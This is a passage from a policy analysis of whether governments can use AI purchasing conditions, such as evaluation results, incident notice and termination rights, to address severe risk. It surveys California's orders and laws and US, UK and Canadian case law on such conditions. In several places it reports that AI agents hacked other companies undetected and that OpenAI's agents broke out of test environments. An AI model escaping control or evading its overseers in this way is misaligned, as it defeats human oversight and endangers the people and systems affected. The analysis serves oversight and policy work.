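- violations of civil rights and civil liberties, including free speech, voting, and protection against unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance

The list omits biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It begins with "including but not limited to", and "public safety" could easily cover a pandemic, so officials were free to add catastrophic risk, but the governor had not told them to. A developer could truthfully sign a certification on all three named subjects without ever testing whether its model helps people make pathogens.

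The order also did not bind any company. Officials had to make recommendations, the governor had to accept them, and the departments had to change the purchasing rules before any supplier would sign anything. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "legally modest in its ambition" for this reason, though it expects large companies to adopt the eventual standards well beyond California.

Two other parts of the order concern who may sell to the state. Under Section 3, the state sought advice on how to keep its bodies from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Under Section 2, the state's chief information security officer must review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, the departments must make sure that agencies can still buy from that company.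 Ropes & Gray report that many people see Section 2 as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Section 2 protects a supplier's access to state contracts and adds no safety requirement.

Section 4 promotes AI use by giving state employees access to approved generative AI tools (systems that produce text, images or other content) and starting a pilot service to guide residents through government programmes.

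The gap on severe risk has two plausible explanations. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* presents the measure as a response to federal contracting practices that, in Newsom's view, threatened privacy and civil rights, so those subjects came first. California also already had SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk directly, and DLA Piper (2026) treats the order as a purchasing supplement to that law. But a government that copied the order without having a law like SB 53 would still lack direct coverage of catastrophic risk.

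### What followed the July deadline

The 120 days ran out on July 28, 2026. As of early December, the state does not appear to have published any recommendations on certifications. Officials may have delivered them privately, since the order required them to report to the governor, not the public. If they did, there is no sign that the recommendations changed any contracts. The preamble to another AI order Newsom issued in September mentions the March order but reports no results from it. California's *Procurement process for GenAI*, the guide departments follow when buying generative AI, lists no new certifications either.

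The September order shows where the state's attention had moved. It followed reports that people had tried to use AI products to make biological weapons and that AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials until November 16 to advise on four changes to state law:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' labs to carry out regular audits
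- having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of reportable incidents to cover more cases of lost control

The resulting recommendations go further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, order emergency shutdowns, and be able to cap recursive self-improvement.

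These rules would apply to developers whether or not they sell anything to California. When severe risk became urgent, California, which has the largest economy of any US state, turned to its power to regulate and left its purchasing rules alone. That is a sensible choice for a government that has both powers. But nobody in California has yet tried to write severe risk into a general purchasing standard, so a province or devolved government that wants to do so has no Californian text to borrow.

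### What California's contracts already require

The terms that do apply come from an earlier order, issued in September 2023. Every written invitation to bid must include a paragraph that agencies may not alter, reproduced in the California Department of General Services' *Solicitations* (2025). A bidder must notify the state if it intends to deliver generative AI, or to use it in work where it would materially affect a state system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. The state can disqualify a bidder that fails to do so. Once notified, the state may add special provisions to the contract or reject a bid that presents "an unacceptable level of risk".

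In early 2025, the California Department of General Services narrowed its requirement that suppliers disclose generative AI. The 2024 rule required notice whenever a product or service included any generative AI. Nearly all office software now includes some, so the old wording would have produced more notices than anyone had time to read. The department's *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) records two other changes. The department abolished the separate disclosure form and moved its generative AI wording into the general conditions for state contracts, so that suppliers must also report AI they introduce later.

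The agency's next steps after a notice depend on the risk level its own chief information officer assigns. If the risk is moderate or high, the agency must consult the Department of Technology and include the special provisions the department advises. Consultation is optional if the risk is low. A contract manager must monitor the technology in every case, and the agency must record the purchase in the state's accounting system.

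The risk level is based on the use, not the model. This is a reasonable way to protect residents, because software that summarises meetings can do them less harm than software that decides whether they get unemployment benefit. But it also means that most questions about severe risk never get asked. An agency that wants a chatbot to draft letters can order one under the pre-negotiated contracts in the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*. For a low-risk use, its officials fill in an assessment, keep it on file and are told not to send it to the department. The chatbot may well run on a frontier model that can find unknown software flaws, but the officials would still be right to rate drafting letters as low-risk.

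A bill in the state legislature dealt more directly with the models themselves. Assembly member Alex Lee, a Democrat, introduced AB 2653 in February 2026 to add a chapter to the state's Public Contract Code. Judging by its title, it centred on a report about "modern foundation models and associated artificial intelligence systems" in state contracts. LegiScan's *CA AB2653* (2026) shows that two committees passed it in April, by 5 votes to 0 and 15 to 0. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which screens bills for cost, then held it on May 14. A committee can do this without a recorded vote or a published reason, so it's hard to know whether money, industry opposition or lack of interest stopped the bill. The two-year session has since ended, so Lee or another legislator would have to introduce it again.

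### What ends up in signed contracts

Kim and Kesari studied what governments got in their AI contracts, rather than what their purchasing policies say they intend to ask for. They sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 contracts in California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% were boilerplate, such as clauses on indemnities and on events outside anyone's control. Another 5.3% dealt with transparency, including audit rights and reporting duties, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

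That is an average of 17 or 18 provisions per contract, of which fewer than one concerns transparency. Only about one cybersecurity provision appears for every two contracts. These counts can mislead a little, because one audit right that an agency uses is worth more than ten that it forgets, and boilerplate such as an indemnity is useful for settling who pays when things go wrong. But without an audit clause, the buyer has no right to audit, whatever else the contract contains.

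None of the study's categories covers severe harm. The cybersecurity clauses concern encryption, data access and breach notices, which protect the government's records but would do little to stop someone from stealing the model. Kim and Kesari don't propose to fill this gap, because their subject is fair and accountable public services. Their minimum list of new clauses covers data governance, bias testing, explanations of high-risk decisions, breach notices and performance benchmarks.

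A case in Michigan shows what such clauses could achieve. From 2013 to 2015, a system the state had bought to detect benefit fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people. Kim and Kesari found no meaningful provision for bias testing, algorithmic transparency or independent auditing in the contract for that system or in the larger contract for its replacement. An auditor with access to the state's files could have sampled the accusations and found that most were false.

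Those files wouldn't help an auditor looking for severe risk. Michigan's claims records can't show whether a model can guide someone through growing a virus, or whether it has escaped from a test environment in San Francisco. For that, the buyer depends on what the supplier, the developer or an outside evaluator chooses to report.

### How far a supplier's own word goes

The best evidence on suppliers' reports comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments that San José launched in 2023. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about their systems' design, training data, testing and governance. More than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed sheets for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from government. Two reviewers with AI expertise scored the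 answers from one to three for how much information they contained.

Suppliers did best at describing what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 earned full marks for that. Twenty-two received the lowest score for describing their training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. One supplier claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". No supplier reported results on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products even when both sheets contained numbers.

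The interviews help explain this. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, and suppliers treated them as advertising, with one hoping to "maximize the eyeballs". The coalition reviews sheets mainly for completeness, not accuracy, and officials often lack the expertise to judge the answers themselves. Some don't want the detail. A finance specialist in a city government told the researchers that what mattered was whether the product solved the problem. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets work better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment, and some officials did respond to vague answers by asking sharper questions.

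The suppliers in the interviews were small, with at most 200 employees, and sold products such as tools for comparing bids. Frontier developers have far larger safety teams and publish much more about their models. But a government that buys through a reseller will often deal with a firm like those in the study. The researchers noticed some suppliers shifting responsibility onto the third parties whose technology they relied on. A reseller asked about tests for dangerous capabilities would have good reason to do the same, and it might not know the answer.

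An attestation in a public contract carries more legal weight than a voluntary fact sheet. Ropes & Gray points out that a company that misrepresents its safeguards to win state business could face liability for fraud or false claims. That threat works only when the statement is precise enough to be proved false. "We take appropriate steps to prevent misuse" would be hard to disprove even after a disaster. A prosecutor could use a statement that gives the date and result of an outside evaluator's test of whether a specific version of the model helps with biological weapons.

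A reviewer who doesn't work for the supplier would be better still. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, has proposed tying federal contracts to safety reviews. The US government has specialists who could do these reviews, but a province or a small state would probably have to rely on outside ones. California may soon make this easier. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and the state must post its criteria for them by May 1, 2027. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. But a government could make an assessment by one a condition of its contract, and it wouldn't need to employ its own specialists to do so.

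### A condition for a province that buys through a reseller

Suppose a Canadian province wants an assistant to draft letters for its health clinics. It buys from a reseller, which gets the model from an American frontier developer. The province has no contract with the developer. A short safety condition might read as follows:

1. **Framework.** The Supplier shall provide only models whose developer has published a safety framework that covers the model provided. The Supplier shall send the Province the current framework before first use and after every change.
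2. **Evaluation results.** Before first use, and before any new version enters service, the Supplier shall give the Province the developer's results from tests for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities and for evasion of human control. For each test the Supplier shall state its name, its date, the model version and who ran it.
3. **Incident notice.** The Supplier shall notify the Province within 72 hours of learning of a serious safety incident that involves the developer's models, including an incident during the developer's internal use. The Supplier shall obtain the developer's written promise to notify it of such incidents without delay.
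4. **Termination.** The Province may suspend use immediately, and end the contract without penalty, if the Supplier breaches this condition, if the developer abandons its framework, or if the Province reasonably concludes that the model presents an unacceptable risk. The Supplier shall then return the Province's data in a usable form.

The reseller owes all four duties because it is the only company that signs. If the developer has published a framework, the reseller can fulfill the first duty by linking to it. An official can check in a few minutes whether the framework exists and covers the model in question, but the province relies on California to check that the developer follows it. According to Ziosi, SB 53 leaves companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and empowers public bodies to verify their claims.

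For the largest models from the largest developers, the first line adds no new requirement, since SB 53 already requires a published framework and New York's RAISE Act soon will. But the main duties in both laws apply only above thresholds of training compute and revenue, while the draft condition covers any model the province buys. That includes a very capable model trained with less compute, or one from a smaller developer such as Cohere. In those cases, a purchase could lead a company to write a framework that no law requires.

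The second line depends on the developer, which holds the results. Some of the information will be public anyway, in the summaries that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. The draft also requires the results themselves, for each version. It requires names, dates and versions to prevent the kind of answer that Kuehnert and colleagues kept finding. The province can check that the reseller has filled every gap and compare the answers with what the developer has published. It can't repeat the tests, and it shouldn't ask for the test questions, because detailed questions about making pathogens would be dangerous to keep in a purchasing office. For more assurance, the province could accept only results that an outside evaluator has confirmed, but it should then expect fewer bids.

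Of the draft's terms, incident notice adds the most to existing law. SB 53 and RAISE both provide for incident reports to state officials, but neither gives a customer in Winnipeg any right to hear about them. The draft creates that right with little extra work for the developer, which would have to tell one more party but not detect anything new. However, the developer has to agree to it, and a reseller with little business of its own may be unable to get that promise. The province could instead require notice of whatever the developer has made public or told the reseller. This is less useful, but the province would still avoid first learning about an incident from a newspaper months later.

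The definition of an incident needs care. SB 53's would be easy to borrow, but in his September order Newsom sought to widen it to cover the recent cases of lost control, which suggests that officials doubted whether it covered them all. A contract can use a broader definition without waiting for California to change its own. No definition solves the problem of late discovery. In the case of OpenAI's agents, a 72-hour deadline that runs from when the developer learns of an incident would have started about two months late. The province would also find out about a missed notice only when the incident came to light some other way, and its remedy would then be the fourth line.

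Only the province can use the right to terminate, and the reseller has to accept the consequences. Little needs checking beyond whether a trigger has occurred. SB 53 and RAISE give customers no such right, though public buyers have reserved similar rights. California's standard clause in 2024 let the state end any contract that presented an unacceptable level of risk, and let it add special provisions at no extra cost. A trigger based on the buyer's reasonable judgement is valuable because evidence about AI risk rarely amounts to a clear breach of contract.

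It is less certain that the province could leave in practice. Kim and Kesari describe how staff come to know the supplier's system better than the work it was meant to support, while the data needed for a switch may be hard to extract. The draft's last sentence addresses the data problem, but the clinics would also need a second supplier or a way to write letters without the assistant, and staff would have to practise the alternative in advance. Even a smooth exit would protect only the province, because the developer would lose one small customer and could keep running the same model for everyone else.

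## When does a buying condition become unlawful regulation?

A government may choose what it buys, but it can't always use its purchases to control what a supplier does elsewhere. Courts in the United States, the UK and Canada have all struck down purchasing decisions for that reason. The leading cases concern labour disputes, apartheid and military rule in Burma. No court appears to have ruled on a purchasing condition about severe AI risk.

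A government buying an AI model could, for example, set a "model condition", which requires that the model has been evaluated for severe risks. It could instead set a "company condition", which requires the seller to follow a safety framework for every model it builds, including those the government isn't buying.

The company condition would do more about severe risk. A developer could satisfy the model condition by testing and selling an older model while its staff used a far more capable, untested one. OpenAI's agents broke out during internal training and tests in 2026, so a condition limited to the product on sale might not have covered them. But the company condition is much easier to challenge in court, because it governs work that the buyer isn't paying for.

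### US states as ordinary buyers and sellers

The US Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts also read it as limiting the states even when Congress has not legislated. Under this "dormant" Commerce Clause, a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. The market participant doctrine exempts a state from these limits when it is itself buying or selling.

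South Dakota owned a cement plant, and in the 1970s it sold about 40% of the output to buyers in other states. When cement ran short in 1978, the state served its own residents first. Reeves, a Wyoming concrete company that had bought 95% of its cement from the plant, had to cut production by 76%. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld the policy by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the Commerce Clause mainly targets taxes and regulations that obstruct private trade, and that a state in business should be as free as a private trader to choose its customers. If South Dakota had ordered private cement makers to put residents first, it would almost certainly have lost.

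Alaska tested the limits of this freedom when it offered about 49 million board feet of state-owned timber for sale, at a reduced price, on condition that the buyer partly process the wood in Alaska before shipping it out. A company that exported whole logs to Japan sued. In *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices of the US Supreme Court concluded that Alaska participated in the timber market but was trying to regulate the processing market, where it did no business. They would not let a state impose conditions with "a substantial regulatory effect outside of" the market in which it participates.

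Only four of the eight justices who took part endorsed that limit. Two others wanted a lower court to consider the question, and two dissented. Justice Rehnquist pointed out in dissent that Alaska could have reached the same result by selling only to companies with Alaskan mills, or by subsidising the mills. But the four justices had a good answer, which was that if putting a condition in a contract were enough to make it lawful, a city could demand local hiring on every project of any company it did business with. The company condition works this way because it uses one purchase to govern everything the supplier builds.

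A state that loses the exemption can still keep the company condition if it passes the ordinary Commerce Clause test, as California's pork law did in 2023. A safety condition that doesn't discriminate between, say, Californian and Texan developers would have a good chance of passing.

### When Congress has passed a law on the same subject

A federal statute is a much bigger threat to a purchasing condition. Wisconsin refused to buy for three years from any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. It barred Gould Inc. because of violations at divisions outside Wisconsin that the company no longer owned. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the state in *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc* (1986). Congress had given a federal board the job of enforcing labour law and had chosen the remedies, so Wisconsin could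 not add a punishment of its own.

Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its money. The justices called this "a distinction without a difference", at least where a law plainly existed to deter violations. They added that the market participant doctrine is based on concerns particular to the Commerce Clause and doesn't settle what states may do once Congress has acted.

Seven years later the US Supreme Court allowed a buying condition that it treated as ordinary purchasing. A Massachusetts agency was under a court order to clean up Boston Harbor without interruption, at an expected cost of $6.1 billion over ten years. It required every contractor to accept a labour agreement that included a ten-year promise not to strike. Non-union contractors argued that federal labour law preempted the requirement. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument in *Building & Construction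 Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually known as *Boston Harbor*, because a private owner could have demanded the same agreement and the agency had tailored its demand to one job that it wanted done quickly and cheaply.

The justices distinguished *Gould* because Wisconsin had looked at conduct unrelated to the company's performance of its state contracts, and had done so to deter lawbreaking. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, later relied on *Boston Harbor* to uphold several labour agreements for New York City's construction projects, so the ruling also helps buyers with more than one project.

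A state acting as a "market participant" is exempt from the constitutional limit imposed by the dormant Commerce Clause. The term is also used in preemption cases, where courts presume that Congress meant to displace state regulation but not ordinary state purchasing, unless Congress has made a different intention clear.

In a third case, a state's buying rule undercut the discretion of federal officials. In 1996 Massachusetts barred its agencies, with some exceptions, from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions, which the president could tighten or lift. The Massachusetts law may well have had some effect, since three of the 34 members of one trade group on the state's list left Burma after the state law passed. The European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization that the Massachusetts law broke the rules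 on government procurement.

In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the federal statute preempted the Massachusetts law, although Congress had not expressly barred state sanctions. The state's permanent boycott left the president with less to offer Burma's rulers, punished business that Congress had chosen to allow, and complicated diplomacy with allies. Sharing Congress's goal did not save the law. The justices left open whether it also interfered with foreign trade in breach of the Commerce Clause, as the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance* had argued. A state that refused to buy from developers because they sold models to a particular foreign government would face the same problems.

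### What a savings clause would add

Congress has not yet passed a comparable statute on frontier AI, though Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) warns that federal officials may be sceptical of the certifications planned under California's Executive Order N-5-26. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form, both *Gould* and the bill's savings clause for state procurement would become relevant.

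The Supreme Court accepted in *Gould* that Congress sometimes intends to leave spending decisions to the states. A savings clause would make that intent explicit, so a state wouldn't have to prove that it had acted like a private buyer. The clause would help the company condition most, because few private buyers would impose that condition.

The clause would not protect every purchasing rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a savings clause in a car safety law did not stop a federal safety standard from preempting state claims that conflicted with it. A developer could likewise argue that a state's buying rule obstructed the federal scheme for verifying safety, even if the clause exempted the rule from the bill's express bar.

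The clause would not necessarily let a state favour local developers either. Six justices agreed in *South-Central Timber* that Congress must make its intention "unmistakably clear" before a state may burden interstate trade in ways the Constitution otherwise forbids. They cited an electricity statute that preserved the states' "lawful authority" over certain exports. The court had held that those words did not change the constitutional limits. Courts would probably read a clause that only protects state procurement from one federal Act the same way.

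### How the two conditions would fare in a US state

If Congress passes nothing, a state could probably impose either condition. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without the savings clause, the model condition would have a reasonable chance of surviving, but the company condition would probably fail.

A developer's best argument against the model condition is that clinics don't need to know whether their letter-writing assistant can help someone culture a virus. The developer would say that because the test has nothing to do with the letters, the state must be trying to regulate. The state could answer that it is declining an unsafe product, as a private hospital group might, and that the developer remains free to sell untested models to everyone else.

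That answer works best for tests related to the state's own use. An agent with access to benefits records might break into other systems or evade the people running it, so tests of cyber abilities and loss of control show how the product could behave under the contract. Biological tests are harder to defend on this ground. For these, the state would do better to argue that it can't risk depending on a model that the developer or the federal government may have to withdraw after an attack.

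The company condition resembles Wisconsin's blacklist, since it reaches models the state will never use and its obvious aim is to change the developer's behaviour. The state's best reply is that a supplier's general practices affect what it supplies. Agents that can break into a developer's own systems could tamper with the model the state relies on. Private customers also commonly ask cloud companies for certificates covering security across the organisation. This is a decent argument for company-wide rules on security and on AI agents that work inside the company, but a poor one for rules about a research model with no connection to the state's systems.

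A duty to publish a framework for every model could also raise a First Amendment objection. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the federal government could not require recipients of AIDS grants to adopt an official view, because the requirement controlled speech outside the funded programme. A developer would cite the case, although a factual safety document is very different from a political pledge.

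### UK: boycotts by local councils

British courts draw a similar distinction by asking why Parliament gave a public body its power. According to PastPaperHero's *R v Lewisham LBC, ex parte Shell UK Ltd*, a student case note, the London borough of Lewisham boycotted Shell UK's products because of Shell's business in apartheid South Africa. The council relied on its statutory duty to promote good race relations. Shell argued that the council's real aim was to influence the group's operations there.

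The court ruled for Shell in 1988. It accepted that a council could consider local race relations when choosing suppliers. But Lewisham also wanted to pressure Shell into leaving South Africa, which Shell had no legal duty to do, and that improper purpose invalidated the whole decision. The House of Lords had reasoned similarly in *Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985), after Leicester banned a rugby club from a council ground because the club wouldn't condemn its players' tour of South Africa. The Lords held that the council could try to persuade the club but could not punish it, because it had "done nothing wrong".

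Parliament went further in section 17 of the Local Government Act 1988, which forbids councils and certain other local bodies from considering listed "non-commercial" matters when they award contracts. Councils can still express an opinion. Local Government Lawyer reports that judges dismissed challenges to boycott resolutions by Leicester and two Welsh councils, Swansea and Gwynedd. 11KBW, a barristers' chambers, explains that section 17 did not apply to a non-binding resolution. A Welsh council could therefore call on a developer to adopt a safety framework, but it would take a legal risk if it then refused the developer's bids for not adopting one.

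These rulings apply only partly to Scottish and Welsh ministers, because section 17 doesn't bind them and they have wider powers than councils. But they must still use a statutory power for the purpose the legislature gave it for. UK Human Rights Blog's *How to divine statutory purpose* (2020) describes a Supreme Court decision against a UK minister who had told local government pension funds not to boycott countries when doing so went against UK foreign policy. The court held that the minister could direct how the funds considered non-financial matters but not which investments they must avoid. Two of the five justices dissented, so judges can disagree about how far a power extends.

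A devolved parliament could answer the *Lewisham* objection by authorising a purchasing condition in statute, but the statute would have to stay within devolved powers. The Scotland Act also prevents Scottish ministers from using their own functions to do what the Scottish Parliament couldn't authorise. A condition requiring safe AI in the health service should fall within those powers. A developer could challenge the company condition as an attempt to use a contract to regulate product safety, which is a reserved matter.

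### What the condition has to relate to in Scotland and Wales

Procurement law sets a more practical limit on ministers, health boards and councils. Scotland kept its own regime, chiefly the Public Contracts (Scotland) Regulations 2015, which put EU procurement rules into Scots law before Brexit. For larger contracts, the criteria for choosing a winner and any special terms on performance must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. They can concern any stage in the product's life, including how the supplier made it.

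The model condition fits this rule well because training and testing are part of making a model. A health board buying a model can therefore ask how the developer evaluated it, even if the tests have little to do with letters. The condition must still be proportionate and treat bidders equally.

The company condition is legally weak. According to a recital in the 2014 EU directive behind the Scottish rules, the required link to the contract's subject matter excludes requirements about "general corporate policy". The EU's Court of Justice had made a similar distinction in a 2012 case about the Dutch province of North Holland's purchase of coffee machines and supplies. The court accepted that a buyer could give credit for fair trade ingredients, because that concerned the goods supplied, but it rejected a broader requirement that bidders meet criteria for socially responsible business. It also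 faulted the province for requiring particular labels, so a Scottish buyer should accept any evaluation of equivalent quality rather than require one named evaluator.

Welsh public bodies have bought under the Procurement Act 2023 and Welsh regulations since February 2025. The Act allows a condition of participation only if it is a proportionate way to ensure that suppliers have the legal and financial capacity, or the technical ability, to perform the contract. Award criteria must relate to the contract's subject matter, which again includes how the supplier produces the goods. The model condition can be part of the specification or an award criterion. A bidder could object that it doesn't need a safety framework for an unrelated model in order to write letters well.

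The best argument for the company condition comes from climate policy. Since 2021, UK central government has required bidders for contracts worth more than £5 million a year to publish a plan for reaching net zero emissions in their UK operations, and the Welsh Government has adopted a similar policy. The commitment is company-wide, and no court appears to have struck down the requirement. But the guidance connects these plans to performance of the contract, and a plan for UK operations would burden an American company less than controls on every model it trains in California.

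### Canada: Vancouver and the provinces

Vancouver's council resolved in 1989 not to buy from Shell Canada until the Royal Dutch/Shell group left South Africa. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the city by five votes to four in *Shell Canada Products Limited v. City of Vancouver* (1994), the leading judgment on such boycotts. The majority held that the city could act only for municipal purposes and that the boycott tried to influence events abroad without an identifiable benefit to Vancouver's residents. It also held that the city had no authority to discriminate against Shell in this way. Justice McLachlin, for the dissenters, thought that judges should defer more to elected councils and that a city could legitimately refuse to deal with a company on moral grounds.

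Her approach has since gained support. In *114957 Canada ltée (Spraytech, Société d'arrosage) et al. v. Hudson (Town)* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a Quebec town's restrictions on pesticides, and the majority drew on her dissent's generous reading of local powers. But the pesticide rules protected people inside the town, so the judgment doesn't support a boycott aimed at conduct overseas.

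*Shell* is about a city with powers delegated by a province. A province is in a much stronger position because it can generally make contracts as a private person can, and its legislature can authorise a purchasing condition by statute. A minister who relies on a statutory power must still respect its purpose. The legislature must also stay within the Constitution, so a court could ask whether the company condition is really about provincial services or about training runs in San Francisco. The legislature can answer that a severe incident could injure people in the province, which is a better argument than Vancouver had.

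Trade agreements are the more immediate constraint. The Canadian Free Trade Agreement, in force since 2017, binds the federal government, provinces and territories. Its procurement chapter covers purchases above set values and requires open, non-discriminatory competition. Buyers may set only those conditions for participation that are essential to ensure a supplier has the capacity and ability to do the work. Technical specifications must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade.

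A province can present the model condition as a technical specification, as long as it accepts equivalent evaluations and doesn't write the test so that only one company can pass. The company condition is hard to justify as "essential". A Toronto reseller that lost a contract could argue in the province's bid review process that its supplier's unreleased models have no bearing on the clinics' letters.

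The province's best response would be to invoke the safety exception in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which covers many provincial, Scottish and Welsh purchases. The exception allows measures necessary to protect public safety or human life, so the province would have to show why testing only the model it buys would not be enough. The developer's internal incidents are good evidence for this. But they also suggest that one province's refusal to buy may not make anyone much safer, which would make it hard to prove that the condition is necessary.

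### Recovering some of the company condition's reach

A buyer can narrow the company condition and still keep some of its value. It could require a safety framework that covers the model it buys, later versions of that model, and any internal AI system that can alter the model or access the buyer's data. The buyer can justify each part by pointing to the product and its own security. This would cover some of the developer's internal agents, but not a dangerous research model that is properly isolated.

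A buyer could also require notice of incidents. The example condition for a province covers serious incidents during a developer's internal use, which makes it closer to unlawful regulation than a request for test results. But it only requires information, and the buyer needs that information to decide whether to keep using the model. A court should find this easier to accept than a required promise about how the developer will run its whole business.

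## Is public purchasing large enough to change what frontier developers do?

A single state, province or devolved government almost certainly buys too little AI to change how a frontier developer trains its models. It may buy enough to get things the developer can easily provide, such as test results or notice of incidents, especially if it buys together with other governments. The law determines which conditions a buyer may set, but the developer decides whether to accept them, based on how burdensome they are and how much the government spends.

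### Why purchasing might be enough

Only a handful of countries have larger economies than California, and no leading developer would want to be shut out of the state. Public customers also bring more than money. A company that handles a state's tax records can cite that work when selling to banks and hospitals, and officials who learn one company's tools tend to keep using them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1, which suggests they valued these customers for more than the immediate revenue.

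Contract terms can also spread from one government to others. Once a developer's staff have written up their test results for California, sending the same document to Oregon takes almost no extra work. The developer may even find it easier to give every customer the same terms than to track who is entitled to what. Ropes & Gray expects something like this with California's planned certifications.

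This case wrongly counts California's whole economy as state government purchasing. Carmakers follow California's emissions rules because those rules cover every new car sold to the state's 39 million residents. A purchasing rule covers only what the government buys, and it buys very little AI.

### What states spend

The best public count of state AI contracts dates from September 2023, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published *Outsourced & Automated*. EPIC sent records requests to agencies in 27 states and the District of Columbia and searched state contract databases. It found 621 contracts for AI or automated decision systems, worth up to about $720 million in total. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calculated from the same data that the median contract was worth about $1 million.

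Such contracts last seven years on average, so $720 million comes to about $103 million a year. Most of it probably never reached a frontier developer. EPIC singles out the vendors Deloitte, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, and much of what states bought in those years was software for scoring benefit claims or predicting crime.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). That is about $90 million a day, so a full year of spending under all 621 contracts would equal a little more than one day of one developer's sales. Doubling the half-year figure gives $32.6 billion a year, which is probably too low because the company was still growing in the third quarter, though more slowly (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

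EPIC's count misses some states and nearly all of the boom in chatbots, and no newer national total appears to exist. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for more than half a million students and staff, or roughly $22 per person per year. Businesses have typically paid around $30 per person per month. US state and local governments employ about 20 million people, including teachers, so these two prices give a rough range for what it would cost to give every employee a chatbot.

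| Purchase | Cost per year | Compared with $32.6 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California State University's ChatGPT contract | $11 million | 0.03% |
| All 621 state contracts | $103 million | 0.3% |
| Ten times as much, to allow for gaps and growth | $1.03 billion | 3% |
| A chatbot for all 20 million employees at the university's price | $430 million | 1.3% |
| The same at $30 a month | $7.2 billion | 22% |

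Spending at the level in the last row would get any developer's attention, but that figure assumes that some 90,000 separate governments all buy from one company at full price. AI agents that do whole jobs could cost far more per employee than a chatbot does, so public spending may grow quickly. But private spending is growing too, so the public share could stay small.

### What a condition costs the developer

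A customer that provides a small share of a company's revenue can still win concessions. Companies fill in long security questionnaires to win contracts far smaller than the university's. Publishing a safety framework for one more model, or adding a province to the list of people to email after an incident, might take a few weeks of staff time, and a sales team would happily arrange that for a $10 million contract.

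Public purchasing is less likely to win conditions that slow the developer down. If a state required an outside evaluation that delayed a new model by a week, and the delay cost Anthropic only 2% of that week's revenue, the company would lose about $13 million. That is more than OpenAI earns in a year from one of the largest university systems in the United States. The developer would also worry about giving its competitors a week's lead. No plausible state contract would be large enough to compensate a company for limiting how it uses AI agents in its own research, where some of the most serious risks arise.

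A developer that dislikes a condition can decline to bid, or leave the bidding to a reseller. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and smaller software dealers also sell to public bodies. Reselling usually weakens the buyer, because the developer may never learn which state asked for what. But it could occasionally help, because states buy office software, storage and much else from Microsoft, which therefore has more to lose from displeasing a governor than Anthropic does. Anthropic also owes the three cloud companies at least $269 billion for computing, according to Rijo, and depends on them far more than it will ever depend on California's government.

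The developer's other choice is to make a separate product for the public buyer, as publishers of American school textbooks do for California and Texas, their largest buyers. *Two States. Eight Textbooks. Two American Stories* (Goldstein, 2020) compared the California and Texas editions of eight history books. The editions had the same publishers and credited the same authors, but differed on subjects such as gun rights and race. Each state had changed the edition it bought without changing the other state's.

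A developer could likewise sell a state an older, thoroughly tested model and change nothing else. Safety documents are harder to limit to one customer, because anyone can read a framework once a company has published it.

### Buying together

Governments can become more attractive customers through cooperative purchasing, in which one government negotiates a contract that many others use. The main American program is NASPO ValuePoint, a division of the National Association of State Procurement Officials.

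One state volunteers to run the competition, usually with help from officials in other states, and signs master agreements with the winning suppliers. Another state joins by signing an addendum, which can include its own terms. Its agencies, and often its cities and universities, can then place orders without running their own competition. All 50 states, the District of Columbia, the US territories and their local governments are eligible.

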